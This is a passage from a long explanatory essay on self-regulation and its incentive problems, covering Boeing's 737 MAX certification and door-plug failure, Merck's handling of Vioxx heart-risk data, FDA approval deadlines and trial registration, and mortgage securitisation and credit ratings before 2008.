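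There is also a case for delegation. The FAA relied heavily on it during the safest period in the history of US airlines, and a committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it, with a law that required the FAA to approve each representative itself and protected whistleblowers at manufacturers. An expert panel created by the law found in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with its representatives, but could still retaliate against them through their salaries and the order of lay-offs.

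### A fine equal to the saving

In January 2021 Boeing settled a federal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5bn, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors based the criminal penalty of $243.6m on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it expects to be caught every time. If it expects to be caught half the time, the fine has to be twice the gain.

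Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign of MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The board had removed Muilenburg in December 2019. He received no severance pay but left with about $62m in shares and pension benefits.

Prosecutors had agreed to drop the charge against Boeing after three years if it improved its compliance. In May 2024 they decided it had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered a new deal without a conviction, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1bn, including $444.5m for the victims' families. The deal raised the fine to $487.2m, twice the original gain, but credited Boeing for what it had already paid. Many families objected. O'Connor dismissed the case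 in November 2025, writing that he did not agree that dismissal served the public but had no authority to refuse it.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, two days before the original agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, covered the opening for an unused emergency exit.

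The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to reach some damaged rivets, but nobody had recorded the job, so no inspector knew there was anything to check. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing correct its repeated failures to record the removal of parts.

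In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the same factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality, and later urged him to stop the production line. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, he was told that the military "is not a profit-making organization". The House staff found no evidence that the problems he reported had caused either crash. The missing bolts fit his warning, although the NTSB's findings concern training and records more than production speed.

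The conflict between the two principals also persisted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1m for violations around the time of the door-plug failure. It alleged that a representative had determined that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee had then pressed the representative to approve it so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fines total less than one-tenth of what an airline pays for a single 737 MAX.

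The FAA has since returned some of the authority it had taken back from Boeing. From 2019, the FAA itself issued the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, which confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume the work, which is standard practice in the industry according to *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026). An airworthiness inspection would not have found the flaw in MCAS, because MCAS was part of the approved design. It might find parts missing from a new aircraft, although a cabin wall hid the place where the bolts were missing.

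Four months later, the Transportation Department's inspector general announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The auditors will examine the FAA's newly revised method of assessing risk at manufacturers, and how it checks the systems that manufacturers use to monitor their suppliers (airliners.de, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, 2026). *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Southwest will soon receive its first MAX 7, the smallest version, possibly as early as 14 December.

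### Why flying is so safe all the same

About 12 airline passengers died for every billion carried worldwide in 2017, the lowest rate on record at the time, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That period of few deaths ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died.

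Better engines, cockpit warning systems and training explain much of this record, but incentives probably helped, since pilots die in the accidents they cause. Most of the victims are customers, and Trout argued that market pressure protects customers better than bystanders. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its fault but not after other crashes.

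The industry has also changed what people gain by admitting a mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the following year. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it will not fine or suspend a person who reported it to NASA within 10 days. This protection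 does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude. The penalty is a 60-day suspension, and the FAA has a 10% chance of noticing.

| Choice | Expected suspension |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 6 days |
| Report without immunity | 60 days |
| Report with immunity | None |

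Immunity makes reporting the safer choice for pilots, who would otherwise face ten times the penalty for reporting a mistake as for staying silent. The FAA gives up some punishment, which could in principle make pilots less careful, but it learns about mistakes it would otherwise have missed. This matters most where accidents are rare, because thousands of near-misses can reveal a pattern that is not visible in a clean accident record. NASA has received more than two million reports, but they cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Nobody has separated the system's effect on accident rates from that of other improvements over the same decades.

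The reporting system did receive complaints about the MAX. In November 2018, after the first crash, a US captain used it to call the flight manual "almost criminally insufficient". But pilots could not report MCAS when they did not know it existed, and the engineers who did know about it worked in offices that the reporting system was not designed to cover.

Independent investigation also changes incentives. The NTSB was originally part of the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. It does not certify aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend, and it does not punish anyone. It blamed the FAA as well as Boeing for both the 787 battery fires and the door plug blowout. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits, which gives companies less reason to fight over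 the wording. Manufacturers still take part in its investigations because the NTSB needs their technical knowledge. It also cannot force the FAA to adopt its recommendations.

### Do poorer airlines crash more?

If financial pressure makes companies cut corners, less profitable airlines should have more accidents, but the evidence is mixed. *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986) found no significant link. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. Rose compared accidents with the previous year's profits, so the accidents are less likely to have caused the low profits, though weak management could have caused both.

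Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, offered a possible reason for the disagreement. Accidents were most likely at airlines whose profits were close to their targets, and less likely at those well above or below. A manager who is just short of a target can reach it with a small saving, which would help little if the gap were large. If this pattern holds, a study that tests for a linear relationship between profit and safety could easily miss the effect.

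These studies cover the airlines that fly and maintain aircraft, not the companies that design them. But Madsen's result fits Boeing better than an explanation based on lack of money, because Boeing's gross profit peaked at nearly $20bn in 2018, the year of the first crash.

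## Vioxx: drug companies that test their own products

Merck took its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) off the market on 30 September 2004, after a trial in which patients on the drug had nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events as patients on a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Vioxx in May 1999, and by 2003 its sales were about $2.5bn a year. An earlier Merck trial had found signs of the same danger in 2000.

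A drug company has even more control over the evidence about its own product than Boeing had over the certification of the 737 MAX. It designs and pays for the trials and often writes up the results, much as AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own models. The FDA reviews the results but seldom runs trials itself. Doctors mostly rely on medical journals, which publish less than the FDA receives.

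### Twenty heart attacks against four

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding. Vioxx belonged to a new class, the COX-2 inhibitors, that chemists had designed to spare the stomach. Merck tested whether it did so in a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of Vioxx a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Vioxx relieved the arthritis as well as naproxen did and cut serious stomach damage by about half, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the drug class.

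VIGOR's researchers also recorded heart attacks. Three of these heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx, were missing from the data Merck and its co-authors sent to the New England Journal of Medicine. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), later set out the figures with and without the three.

| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk |
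|---|---|---|---|
| All, as submitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All, complete | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Those with no medical reason to take aspirin, as submitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Those with no medical reason to take aspirin, complete | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

The complete figures amount to one extra heart attack for every 169 patients treated for a year. Kirchner reported in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, that treating 41 patients for a year with Vioxx instead of naproxen would prevent one serious stomach event. If naproxen had no effect on the heart, Vioxx at the high dose used in VIGOR caused about one extra heart attack for every four serious stomach events it prevented.

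Merck argued that naproxen had lowered the risk of heart attacks. The published article, *Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2000), gave percentages instead of numbers of heart attacks and described the difference as a reduction in risk with naproxen. It suggested that naproxen protects the heart as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them.

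Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain a fivefold difference on its own, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. But 24 heart attacks are too few for a precise estimate. The true ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.7, which would have required naproxen to prevent about 40%. Merck's explanation was doubtful in 2000 but not absurd, and a placebo trial could have tested it.

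The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to see whether Vioxx would prevent new growths in the colon. Merck gave Vioxx or a placebo to 2,586 people who had already had such growths. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clotting events among patients on Vioxx and 26 among those on the placebo. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the rates as 1.5 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. Because the comparison group took a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference, and Merck withdrew the drug.

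### What the litigation documents added

Patients' lawsuits uncovered some 20 million pages of Merck's internal documents, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. One of them, a memorandum of 5 July 2000, led the journal's editors to publish their expression of concern. The editors had known about the three extra heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made updated data public, but had assumed they had happened too late to include. The memorandum showed that at least two of the authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. The editors also found, from a computer disk, that someone had deleted other data on heart risks from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

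None of the three missing patients had a medical reason to take aspirin, so leaving them out supported the article's reassuring conclusion that the extra risk was concentrated in patients who should have been taking aspirin anyway. But the omission changed the overall result only modestly, and the published count of 17 heart attacks with Vioxx against four with naproxen was already alarming. The article probably misled readers more by describing a possible danger of Vioxx as a benefit of naproxen.

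Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had privately reached the opposite conclusion. In an email of 9 March 2000, he wrote that the cardiovascular events were real and came from the way the drug worked. He later testified that other data had changed his mind. The email shows that someone with the authority to order a proper test had seen the need for one, but it does not prove that Merck's public explanation was insincere.

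Other documents concerned a trial called ADVANTAGE, which also compared Vioxx with naproxen. Scolnick described it as one of a set of "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant", according to a press report quoted in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). Researchers who read the internal files for the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2008 concluded that Merck's marketing division had designed ADVANTAGE as what doctors call a seeding trial, meant to get family doctors used to prescribing the drug.

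The published report of Merck's ADVANTAGE trial of Vioxx left out some patients' deaths, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine. The report's lead author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and wrote the first draft. Asked about one disputed death, he said he had relied on the heart data the company gave him. Lisse had access only to the facts that Merck chose to give him, although readers would normally take an academic lead author as a sign of independent checking.

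### Merck's defence

Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly because it had given the VIGOR results to the FDA, had seen no comparable excess of heart attacks in its earlier placebo trials, and had withdrawn the drug voluntarily within days of learning the APPROVe result. The VIGOR authors replied that the three missing heart attacks happened after the cut-off date that the trial's plan had set for heart problems.

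However, the trial kept counting stomach problems for about a month after it stopped counting heart attacks. By the editors' figures, the article counted heart attacks over roughly 2,315 patient-years on Vioxx, although the patients had been followed for 2,698. The editors stood by their concern in 2006, because a trial that stops counting harms before benefits tends to make the drug look better than it is.

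In 2007, after winning most of the cases that had reached a jury, Merck agreed to pay $4.85bn to settle the bulk of the US claims without admitting fault. This was slightly less than two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950m to resolve government claims and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

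Merck could afford to pay damages, so it was not judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Liability was still weak because heart attacks are common. If a drug doubles the risk, half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and no medical test can identify which ones. An individual patient will therefore struggle to prove that the drug caused their heart attack, even when the harm across all patients is clear.

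### How many people did Vioxx harm?

For the same reason, nobody can count the victims directly. In the best-known estimate, published in The Lancet in 2005, FDA safety officer David Graham and colleagues wrote that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives a figure of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal.

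Graham and colleagues estimated how many extra cases of serious heart disease Vioxx caused. They used the number of prescriptions, a normal rate of heart disease, and the increase in risk seen in trials, which was about twofold at ordinary doses and fivefold at high ones. For example, if a million people took an ordinary dose for a year, and 8 in every 1,000 would normally have developed serious heart disease, doubling the risk would add 8,000 cases.

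The result depends heavily on these inputs. The fivefold figure came from VIGOR, so it is too high if naproxen protected the heart. In the patient records that Graham's team studied, people on ordinary doses of Vioxx had about 1.5 times the risk of people on a rival drug, celecoxib. Using that ratio instead of two would halve the estimate for ordinary doses.

Merck argued that the danger appeared only after 18 months of use, which would have spared most patients because they took the drug for less time. But in 2006 the journal that published APPROVe issued a correction removing the statements about 18 months, because the paper had misdescribed the statistical test behind them. An estimate of tens of thousands of extra cases is reasonable, but it is extrapolated from fewer than 100 events in two trials.

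### What the regulator saw and doctors did not

The FDA received the full VIGOR data and put them on its website in early 2001. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that by 2002 independent researchers had used previously unpublished data from the FDA's files to show a statistically significant increase in serious clotting events. A doctor who read only the journals would have found the danger harder to see. The editor's note in the family doctors' digest treated the choice between the two drugs as a question of cost.

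The FDA did not make full use of what it knew. It could not yet order a company to add a warning, so it negotiated with Merck at length, and the drug's label did not reflect VIGOR until April 2002. Heavy advertising to patients continued after the label changed. A Lancet editorial quoted in KevinMD's *The Lancet on Vioxx* (2004) blamed "blindly aggressive marketing by Merck" and complacency among regulators.

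Companies must report all their main trials to the FDA to get a drug approved, so the agency's files can also be used to measure how much is missing from the journals. The psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues did this in 2008 for 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants.

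| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials whose publication agreed with the FDA | 11% | 47% |
| Effect of the drugs, from FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect of the drugs, from journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The effect is the difference between drug and placebo, divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. A negative trial here is any that the FDA did not judge clearly positive. Some negative trials were never published. Others looked positive when published because their authors left out unfavourable results or swapped the main measure for a secondary one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* counts ten such trials in the larger set it analyses.

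The makers of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, ran seven trials. Five were negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals, so the published effect size was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA files. However, when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the journals no longer exaggerated the newer drugs' overall effect.

These comparisons measure whether drugs work, so they provide little evidence about whether companies hide harms, and they cover only one type of drug. But they show that Merck's handling of ADVANTAGE was not an isolated lapse, since a company can mislead doctors by choosing which results they read, even if it falsifies none.

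### The same drug under different sponsors

Industry-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor's drug, but this alone doesn't show bias, because companies may simply fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one out of three trials with other funders.

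Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo illustrate the method:

| Who funded the trials | Patients who improved on paroxetine | Patients who improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its manufacturer | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Others | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect is the gap between the two differences, or 14 percentage points. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective relative to the other treatments when its maker was involved in the trial. Most of the evidence came from antidepressants, and the result for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

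Oostrom found that sponsored trials had similar doses, lengths and patients to other trials of the same drug pair. The features she could measure explained only about 4% of the effect, though with wide uncertainty. Selective publication explained far more. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find reduced the effect by 20%. If companies had run about four trials for each known one, as registration data suggested, the reduction would be about 90%, assuming that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she found.

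If this is right, making companies publish every result could solve most of the problem while still letting them run their own trials. It would not stop them from testing their drugs against weaker competitors, which Oostrom also found they tend to do. VIGOR was published, and its main weakness was that the choice of comparison drug left two possible explanations for the result.

### Deadlines and fees at the FDA

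The FDA has incentives of its own. In the 1980s patients with AIDS and other diseases protested that the agency approved drugs too slowly, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, now six months for important new drugs and ten for others. Fees covered about half of the $680m the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

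The regulator's position resembles that of the factory worker in the multitask problem. Anyone can see whether the FDA met a deadline, but a poor decision may take years to become apparent. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) adds that missing the targets put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that reputation matters too, because investors and patient groups start to criticise the agency as a deadline approaches.

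The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA acted. After they were introduced, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve an important drug still under review in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

It is harder to establish whether the rush made drugs less safe. In March 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of others. Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, and his colleagues replied that the data contained errors and that the link was not robust. Carpenter admitted missing four or five serious warnings but said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch". In his corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

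The ratio was nearly five before the correction and three after it. The percentages are based on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few classification errors could change the ratio substantially. In the longer sample of 2012, the odds of a new serious warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high.

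Other researchers have disagreed about the link:

- A study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, described by Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, also linked approval near a deadline to more safety problems.
- A study of more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997 could not use closeness to the deadline to predict withdrawals or serious warnings, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.
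- Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of serious warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Nardinelli was one of the authors.

The last result does not contradict Carpenter's. The fees paid for more reviewers, which may have improved the average review even if the deadlines made some reviews worse. The 2008 study found fewer problems with drugs approved after the deadline, which counts against a possible explanation that drugs approved near a deadline look worse because difficult drugs take longer to review.

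Regulators seem to hurry approvals at the end of the year even when no company is paying for speed and they have no formal deadline to meet. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved 18.6% of drugs in December, more than twice the share of an average month. These drugs later had more reported side effects. The researchers put the loss at 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year, but they could not measure the lives saved by getting drugs to patients sooner.

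A few more months of FDA review in 1999 would probably not have prevented the harm from Vioxx. The FDA approved the drug close to its six-month deadline, but the strongest evidence of danger came from the VIGOR trial in 2000, and the FDA then took until 2002 to change the label.

### Registering trials in advance

A public register can make it harder to hide a trial. Researchers record the trial and its main measure of success before they enrol patients, so that others can notice if the results never appear or the measure changes. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The number of registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

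In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most drug trials and to post the results of many of them. The same law let the FDA order new safety warnings, a power it had lacked when it negotiated with Merck.

Registration seems to work. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials, though the second result was only weakly significant. Turner and colleagues list registration numbers for 22 of the 30 newer antidepressant trials. All 22 were published in journals, although two appeared only in a combined analysis that made them look positive. None of the six unpublished trials has a number listed. However, most of these six were probably older trials, and attitudes to secrecy were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

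Compliance with the duty to post results has been much weaker. Researchers at Oxford reported in The Lancet in 2020 that about 41% of the trials covered by the law had posted results within the required year, and 64% had posted them at all. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, but by 2020 the government had never imposed one. By 2022 the fines it could have collected exceeded $5bn, according to Turner and colleagues. The journal editors could not fine anyone, but companies wanted to publish trials in their journals, partly because sales staff use published articles to promote drugs to doctors.

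## Banks before and after 2008: mortgages, ratings and bonuses

The financial crisis of 2008 began with American home loans. Lenders had made more and more loans to people with weak credit records, known as subprime borrowers, and sold most of the loans to investors. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the investment bank Bear Stearns had to sell itself to a rival in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. The investors who bought the loans had relied on information from people who profited from the sales, much as doctors had relied on Merck for the facts about Vioxx.

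Mortgage records cover millions of similar loans, so economists could test whether lenders took less care when someone else would bear the loss, but they still disagree about the answer.

### One loan from broker to investor

Suppose a family borrows $200,000 in 2005 to buy a house. A broker finds them a lender, which funds the loan from a short-term credit line and soon sells it to an investment bank. The bank pools it with 999 others and issues securities that pay out as the families repay, a process called securitisation. A rating agency grades the securities, and insurers, investment funds and other banks buy them.

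| Link in the chain | Source of income | When the money arrived | Loss if the family stopped paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Commission | When the family took the loan | None |
| Lender | Sale of the loan | Usually within months | The loan itself if the default came in the first three months, otherwise usually little |
| Investment bank | Fees and profit on the securities | When investors bought them | Only on securities it kept |
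| Rating agency | Fee from the investment bank | Around the time of the sale | None directly, though its reputation could suffer |
| Investor | Interest | Over many years | Most of it |

Everyone except the investor had collected their money before anyone could know whether the family would repay.

The investment bank split the claims on each pool into layers called tranches. A pool of 1,000 such loans is worth $200m. Suppose a bottom tranche of $10m absorbs the first losses, a middle tranche of $30m absorbs the next, and a top tranche of $160m loses nothing until the other two are gone. If a fifth of the families default, and selling their houses recovers half of each loan, the pool loses $20m. The bottom tranche becomes worthless and the middle one loses a third of its value, but the top one loses nothing. A rating agency could therefore justify giving its best grade, AAA, to most of a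 pool of risky loans.

Banks also bought middle tranches from many pools and divided them again in the same way. The result was a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), most of which was also rated AAA. Those ratings were reasonable if the pools would suffer losses at different times. But if a housing slump costs every pool $40m at once, every middle tranche becomes worthless, and so do the AAA notes built from them.

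Banks suffered most of the recorded losses in the 2008 crisis. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) lists about $520bn of losses at financial institutions, of which banks bore $404bn, or 78%, and insurers and asset managers the rest. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) explain in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that banks had kept the most senior and most junior tranches, where their risk models were poor. The simplest account of the crisis, that banks sold bad loans to unsuspecting outsiders, can explain careless lending but not why banks kept so much of the risk.

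### Loans just above and below a credit score of 620

A lender can judge an applicant by hard information, such as a credit score, and by soft information, such as how secure the person's job seems. Soft information takes effort to collect, and a later buyer of the loan cannot easily check it. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore has little reason to collect it, which is another case of the multitask problem.

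Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2007) using the FICO score, which summarises a person's record of repaying debts but leaves out income. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had urged caution with borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, so a lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 instead of 619. The borrower with 621 should be only slightly safer.

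Keys and colleagues studied more than a million securitised loans from 2001 to 2006, focusing on those for which the lender had asked for little or no proof of income. There were about twice as many of these loans just above the 620 line as just below it. Over the whole period, those just above the line were 10–25% more likely to default within two years. The default rate jumped at the line by 2.3 percentage points for loans made in 2005, when the average was 7.8%, and by 4.4 points for loans made in 2006, when the average was 15.5%.

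Several checks supported their explanation:

- Interest rates and the size of the loan relative to the house were about the same on both sides of 620.
- When borrowers had fully documented their income, so that soft information mattered less, loans that were easier to sell did not default significantly more often.
- The gap also appeared at independent lenders, which had too little capital to keep loans and so could not have been saving the best ones for themselves.
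- In Georgia and New Jersey, the gap shrank while strict lending laws discouraged securitisation, and returned after the states relaxed them.

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman agreed that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but disagreed about the reason. In 1995, Freddie Mac sent guidance to lenders, not investors, asking for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar instructions, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used. In Bubb and Kaufman's account, lenders examined a borrower with a score of 619 more closely because they were following the guidance, even if they meant to keep the loan.

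Such a rule can make sense without any moral hazard. Suppose a default costs a lender $100,000, and a detailed check costs $1,000 and catches half of the people who would default. The check is worthwhile only for applicants whose chance of default is above 2%, because 2% × ½ × $100,000 = $1,000. The lender therefore checks applicants just above 2%, and about 1% of its loans to them go bad, while about 2% go bad among the unchecked applicants just below the threshold. The default rate is thus higher on the safer side of the threshold, even if the lender keeps every loan.

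If defaults jumped at a credit score of 620 because loans above it were easier to sell, the share of loans that lenders sold should have jumped there too. Keys and colleagues could not check this with their main data, which contained only securitised loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included the loans lenders kept.

| Loans made in 2003–2007 | Jump in default rate | Change in share of loans sold |
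|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-sized loans, at 620 | 3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Ordinary-sized loans, at 660 | 2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, at 620 | 3.4 points | +2.0 points |

Keys and colleagues replied that the private market was separate, and that including loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had hidden the effect. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the ordinary-sized loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also pointed out that the laws in Georgia and New Jersey restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed default rates without affecting securitisation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then used data on both sold and kept loans and still found that securitisation affected the screening of subprime loans with little documentation, partly through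 how quickly lenders could sell them.

The 620 cutoff is weak evidence of moral hazard, because lenders had been told to treat borrowers above and below it differently whatever happened to the loans. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, by Rajan, Seru and Vig, provides evidence that does not depend on the cutoff. They fitted a statistical model of defaults to data from years when lenders securitised fewer subprime loans. When they applied it to later years, it predicted too few defaults among borrowers for whom soft information mattered most, as one would expect if lenders had stopped collecting that information.

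Bubb and Kaufman report that lenders already securitised 65% of new US mortgage lending in 1993, compared with 68% in 2006. In the subprime market, however, the share rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006, according to Keys and colleagues. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could audit loans, make lenders buy them back and stop dealing with lenders who broke the rules. Bubb and Kaufman conclude that buyers this large could control lenders' screening to some extent. A lender's promise to buy back bad loans is worth much less if the lender has little capital, because it may fail just when many loans go bad.

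### Ratings that the seller pays for

Investors rely on credit ratings, but the issuer of a security chooses the rating agency and pays its fee, much as a company chooses and pays its auditor. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that the sale of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) usually depended on its getting certain minimum ratings. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. An agency that insisted on a stricter rating could therefore lose the business without protecting any investors.

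Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three major rating agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually did. On average, the actual share was 12.1 percentage points higher, and 84% of the adjustments to the model's result were upward.

The agency made its largest adjustments to the CDOs with the worst model results. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the value, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing in the top fifth.

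An adjustment can be legitimate, since a model leaves things out, but Griffin and Tang found that neither the manager's experience nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments. CDOs with large adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than others, which suggests that the analysts had not been correcting the model's mistakes. The agency had also applied a looser standard than the one it reported. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met its stated limit on the probability of default for that grade. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed its model and its own standard, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB, three letter grades lower.

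There is less evidence about what the analysts intended. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including one in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Because issuers chose who rated their securities, they may have shopped around for the most lenient agency, or the agencies may have relaxed their judgements to match their rivals. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, an analysis of the downgrades of 2007 and 2008, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which counts against shopping as the whole explanation. It also found that agencies adjusted their results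 upward when a competitor had used more lenient assumptions. The two analyses measured different outcomes, and both kinds of behaviour may have occurred.

### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

After the crisis, many people blamed bankers' bonuses. Others replied that pay could not have encouraged recklessness, because bank bosses had lost fortunes. The heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman each lost more than $900m on paper after their banks' share prices peaked in early 2007.

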